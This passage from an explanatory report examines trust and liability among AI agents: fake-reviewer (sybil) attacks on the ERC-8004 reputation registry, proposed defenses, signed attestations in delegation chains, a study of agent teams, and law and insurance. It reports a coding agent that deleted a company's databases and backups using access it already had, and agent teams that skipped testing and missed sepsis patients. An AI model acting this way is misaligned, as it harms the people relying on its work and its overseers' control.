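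The largest groups are unlikely to be coincidental, given how their reviewers behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, one address had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases and once submitted 6,295 ratings within 24 hours. On Base, one operator had funded 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each address rated ten agents, always with a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The main rule would have missed this group because a contract had sent the money.

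Such patterns are strong evidence that the ratings weren't independent, but weaker evidence that every flagged reviewer wanted to inflate a score. When the researchers removed the flagged ratings from agents that also had unflagged ones, scores fell by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if the flagged ratings were false praise. But scores rose by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed on Base. Some of the flagged reviewers may have been automated rating services that used several addresses, though a client would still be wrong to count their ratings as separate opinions.

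A second analysis doesn't depend on the flagging rule. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined Ethereum's data up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents had no ratings from clients. Only 35 agents had ratings from more than four clients, and agents rarely rated each other. A participant in the discussion objected that agents may do much of their work without the ledger recording it. That is possible, but clients choosing a worker from the registry can't use unrecorded experience.

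### Did anyone promise that the average was reliable?

The designers can reply that they never meant the raw average as a trust signal. The contract's summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers to include, which docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, describes as a precaution against Sybil attacks and spam. The draft on Ethereum's site warned that fake agents could still inflate their reputations. The designers expected other companies to build services that rate the reviewers, and saw their own contribution as making the ratings public in a common format.

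This describes the design fairly and answers part of the criticism. If A includes only ratings from five clients it knows, a stranger's rating of −155,000 has no effect. But a client that already knows reliable reviewers has less need for a public registry, and a client that doesn't know any must rely on someone else's filter.

QuickNode (2026) runs a website for browsing registered agents that calculates their scores only from values between 0 and 100 under approved labels. This would exclude the −155,000 value but not a false 100. Xiong and colleagues also mention Helixa, which computes its own score for agents on Base, but they conclude that the broader system for judging reviewers does not yet exist.

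Better filters would also have few genuine ratings to work with. On Base, 24,822 agents had none left after the researchers removed the flagged ratings, so no formula could give those agents a meaningful score.

The designers also dropped two restrictions from their earlier drafts. In the draft on Ethereum's site, scores had to be between 0 and 100, and a reviewer needed signed permission from the agent. The score limit would have prevented the attack that used a single extreme rating. Requiring permission would have stopped strangers from damaging B's score, but B could have refused it to a critical client and granted it to 49 fake ones. The version that launched bars only an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, and an owner can get around this by using a new address.

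### Repairing the score

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team and recommend six changes:

- a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that websites can hide the placeholders
- a fixed unit and range for each label
- medians or trimmed averages instead of plain ones, with a limit on each reviewer's influence
- a reference to a real payment or task in every rating
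- a cost for each rating that rises with its influence, such as a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose
- a default filter that limits the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder.

The median would be much harder to move than the average, but at current fees an attacker could still outnumber the 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent for about 4.20 dollars on Base. The limit per funder would therefore matter more than the choice of formula, because it would force the attacker to find many separate sources of money. It would also penalise genuine clients who use the same exchange.

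Proof of payment may help less than it seems. On Base, 770 ratings claimed to have proof of payment, and the rule flagged 713 of them. At least 669 of the 770 pointed to a real payment, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings did. Either some operators were paying their own agents or the rule flagged some real customers. An operator who pays its own agent gets most of the money back, so the main cost of such a rating is the fees.

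*Anduin* (2026) proposes calculating reputations from payments instead of ratings. It models 66.1 million x402 payments over 157 days as a network and derives scores from the flows between buyers and sellers. The method is meant to force an attacker to spend more as the market grows. But a payment record shows only that someone bought a service. If a client pays before checking the work, the record is the same whether the work is good or bad.

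### AgentValve: limiting the loss

AgentValve accepts that clients will sometimes trust the wrong worker. By reserving trust for each payment, it limits how much they can lose.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 trust connections derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five parts of the network as malicious and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each. Under two simpler policies that based spending limits on the number or value of good reports, 10,000 identities put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one. Under AgentValve, the amount at risk stayed the same. The design guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the design.

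It is less certain that honest agents could still do business. Of 100 trial payments on the same network, 44 were impossible because the connections had too little capacity, and AgentValve admitted at most 50. It admitted nearly all payments on artificial networks in which every agent had six connections. Zhang and colleagues expect a larger market to look more like those networks, but a new system would have to stay in use until the market grew.

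New workers can buy their first trust from one of the founding agents for a nonrefundable fee of the same amount. A fake worker that wants to steal 10 must first pay 10. An honest newcomer also pays the fee. At a profit of 2 per repair, B would need five jobs to earn it back.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses. Suppose clients can have at most 20 at risk with a dishonest worker. If they don't notice bad work before the feedback deadline, AgentValve treats their silence as neutral and releases the 20 for new payments. After 50 such rounds, the clients have lost 1,000.

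Mistaken approval is worse because it raises the limit. Each good report increases the client's trust in the worker by the amount of the payment. If A approves 50 repairs at 10 each without noticing B's faulty rule about identical payments, A's trust in B grows by 500. AgentValve would then let A risk 500 on a single job.

A malicious client can also hire a worker through a chain of honest agents and leave an unjustified bad report, which permanently reduces trust along the whole chain. In the worst case tested, with chains of 16 connections, each unit the attacker had paid to honest agents destroyed 15 units of trust between them. On the Ethereum network, the average loss peaked at 3.6 units per unit paid.

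### Is the validation registry in use?

The validation registry was supposed to provide stronger evidence than ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no copy of it on the main networks they studied. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, lists it only on test networks, explaining that the working group was still settling how to handle statements from trusted execution environments. In July, 0G Labs (2026) reported that its own blockchain had joined the standard, and listed the identity and reputation registries but no validation registry. The validation registry therefore still seems not to be in regular use.

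In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer describes software that would connect the registry to a system for settling disputes about computations. The system's verdict would go into both the validation and reputation registries, so a worker's score would include some results that somebody had checked.

Even with a working registry, A would have to decide whom to believe. Under the draft on Ethereum's site, only B's owner or operator can request a check, and they name the validator in the request. B could submit only its best jobs and pick a lenient validator. And most of the methods the draft suggests, such as re-execution and cryptographic proofs, would confirm only that B's program ran as stated.

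## Who answers when a chain of agents fails?

Suppose agent A hires agent B for 10 to fix software that charges customers twice, and B pays agent C to write a test that reproduces the bug. C's test never triggers the bug, so it passes on both the old software and the repaired version. B doesn't notice C's mistake and signs a statement that the repair passes a sound test. A relies on that statement and releases the money. A month later, customers are still being charged twice, and sorting out the problem has cost A's owner 500.

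### Signed reports up the chain

A can't easily check C's work because it has no contract with C, B may want to keep its supplier secret, and the three agents may use different monitoring systems. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that each agent check only the agent it hired. B checks C's work, writes a short report that might include a quality score, signs it and sends it to A. When B delivers the repair, it also hands over all the signed reports (attestations) from further down the chain. A then checks B's own work and how B checked C.

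Verifying B's checks is the difficult part. In the proposal, A verifies the signed attestation and relies on a trusted third party's certification of B's monitoring. In the example, the signature is genuine but the report is wrong. A would learn more if the report included the result of running C's test on the old software, where a good test must fail. A could also repeat a few of B's checks, chosen at random.

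Signatures are better suited to showing who hired whom and who released what. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which each company's software signs a hash of whatever its agent releases. When an agent hires one from another company, both companies sign a record of it. If only C's company had to sign, someone who stole C's key could falsely claim that B had hired C. The signed evidence would prove that B hired C and that C released the faulty test, but it would not prove whether the test was correct. In a local test of 30 tasks, this evidence increased the average running time from 771 to 813 milliseconds.

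Tracing an action back to a person is harder. *AI Identity* (April 2026) reported that no protocol could prove which person had authorised an agent's action three or four steps down a chain. It cited a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility into communications between agents. Liu and Yu's design, published in August, addresses part of the problem by showing which companies agreed to each step.

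### How errors add up

Suppose each agent's verdict on the one below it is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that every verdict in the chain is right is then

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\% \text{ for five verdicts}, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 60\% \text{ for ten}.$$

For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

If the agents run on similar models, their errors tend to coincide. This actually makes it more likely that the whole chain is right. In the extreme case where all ten agents go wrong on the same jobs, every verdict is right 95% of the time. But, as with panels of evaluators, correlated errors make a second check of the same work much less useful. If A checks C's test again after B, the chance that both verdicts are wrong is

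$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is each agent's error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With $p = 0.05$, this is 0.25% if the errors are independent and 5% if they always coincide.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired answers. At that correlation, A and B would both be wrong 2.9% of the time, almost twelve times as often as if their errors were independent. In the paper's tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors within a company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were also much less accurate. A different kind of check, such as running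 the repaired software on last month's payments, may therefore be more useful than another model's opinion.

### Liability firebreaks

Because Tomašev and colleagues would have B answer to A for C's part too, A claims its loss from B, and B can then try to recover the money from C under their own contract. In a long chain, however, the person who gave the original order can't be expected to audit every subcontractor. They therefore propose liability firebreaks, points fixed in advance at which an agent must do one of two things:

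- accept full responsibility for everything that happens below it, which in effect insures the client against the subcontractors' failures
- stop and ask the person behind the job for new authority.

Taking responsibility for failures costs B money. If 1% of such jobs go wrong and each failure costs 500, B will pay an average of 5 per job. That is more than its profit of 2, so B would have to raise its fee from 10 to 15 to earn as much as before. B also can't keep its promise unless it has 500 when the claim arrives.

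Stopping to ask takes a person's time, and people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control is part of the chain only to take the blame. They would make firebreaks stricter for irreversible actions, such as financial trades, than for drafting an email.

An alternative is to divide the responsibility. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) gives each agent a share that depends on how much of the decision it passed on. If A passes 80% of the decision to B, and B passes half of that to C, then B and C each bear 40%. The paper states that the shares always add up to one, but that is true only if they include the 20% that A kept, which its formula leaves out. With A's share included, A would bear 100 of the loss of 500, and B and C 200 each. This may seem fairer to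 B, but A would have to pursue two parties, and somebody would have to decide what "80% of the decision" means. A firebreak is simpler for A, and it gives B a strong reason to choose C carefully.

*RAILS* (2026), a design for settling trades between agents, is meant to create the same incentive through reputation. Both sides sign a new obligation each time an agent delegates work, and B's record reflects its choice of C as well as its own performance.

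### When every agent does only its own part

A chain can also fail because each agent completes its part and nobody looks at the whole, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. To measure this, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They used five Claude models and ran each combination about 30 times.

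In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

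The teams tended to miss more patients than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on a different job, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

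In transcripts of the sepsis runs, the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program on real data, notice missed patients or try to fix the problem, which may explain the gap. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the behaviours caused the gap, because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. For the news recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16%.

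The researchers then tried to close the gap. In one version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change anyone's files. In another, the manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the safety score compared with an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
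|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Naming a lead was enough to close the average gap on the sepsis job, but did almost nothing for the recommender without the document. The effect on the sepsis job also varied by model, with a gain of 79 points for Mythos Preview and none for Opus 4.1. Telling every coder that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having the agents review each other's work.

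These agents shared a goal and a workspace. On an open market, C might refuse to let another company's agent change its code, and somebody would have to pay the lead. B could still name one agent to test the finished repair on real payments before delivery. That agent would probably have found that customers were still paying twice.

### A key can't be sued

A signature ties the faulty report to B's key, but the only money attached to that key is B's deposit. If B deposited 150 and A lost 500, A is still short by 350. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a summary of mostly American law by the law firm Dickinson Wright, nobody can sue an agent, fine it or jail it. To recover the rest, A's owner has to find the person or company behind B.

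*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes authenticated delegation, in which a user signs a digital authorisation that lets others verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what it may do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds an agent identifier, a file about one running agent that can include certificates of how it behaves. It also argues that linking an agent to the legal identity of a person or company is useful even when that person or company isn't fully to blame, because an employee, a manager and their employer might share responsibility.

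According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe two ways to hold agents accountable. The law could tie each agent to a responsible human, or make the agent a legal person with its own assets to pay claims. The second option has the same weakness as a deposit, since a claim can't recover more than the agent owns, and an operator could leave risky agents with few assets.

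### What does current law say?

Existing American law suggests that the operator is responsible. According to Dickinson Wright, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A contract made through software can bind the software's user even if no person reviewed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer.

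Baker Botts notes that part of this has been law in California since January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316*, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. B's operator therefore couldn't argue that B caused the harm autonomously, but it could argue that C's operator was partly at fault.

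In the repair job, customers would probably claim against A's owner. A's owner could then claim against B's operator under their contract, and B's operator could claim against C's. A claim against the company that built B's model may fail. One major provider's terms, quoted by Dickinson Wright, make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Anita Srinivasan (2026), then a graduate law student, argues that emerging legal frameworks assume a single agent and don't fit chains that cross several companies.

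The law is least settled when an agent does something that nobody intended. Computer crime laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. A bill that two US senators announced in October 2026 would make builders and operators liable for hacking by their agents. That month, The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reported that courts had mostly not yet dealt with the question.

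### Who would insure the chain?

Insurance could pay A even if B's operator had too little money, but ordinary policies may not cover this kind of loss. Cyber insurance is typically designed for attacks by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent used access it already had to delete a company's databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A loss like this, with no attacker, may not trigger the policy. Some policies also cap AI claims at a fraction of the overall limit, such as 500,000 dollars out of 5 million. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, notes that the victim's own cyber policy may well pay for an attack by an agent, but the operator's policy will not automatically cover harm to others.

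Insurers are beginning to offer specialised cover. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy, available from January 2027, for small American businesses that use agents. It is designed to cover agents that exceed their authority or produce inaccurate work, among other things. But Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that such risks are hard to price because insurers have few past claims to learn from.

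Shared models make pricing even harder. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 repairs, each with a 1% chance of a loss of 500, and charges the expected cost of 5 per job, collecting 50,000 in total. If the failures are independent, claims will almost certainly stay below 65,000. If all the workers use one model and fail together, there is a 1% chance that claims reach 5 million, a hundred times the premiums. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon similarly said that the industry can absorb one loss of 400 million dollars, but not 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's error.

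Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that a panel in Washington discussed making insurance compulsory for catastrophic risks, modelled on the American law on nuclear accidents. For a repair with a fee of 10, a single policy covering all of an operator's agents may be more realistic. The insurer would then have a reason to ask how B checks its subcontractors before setting the premium.
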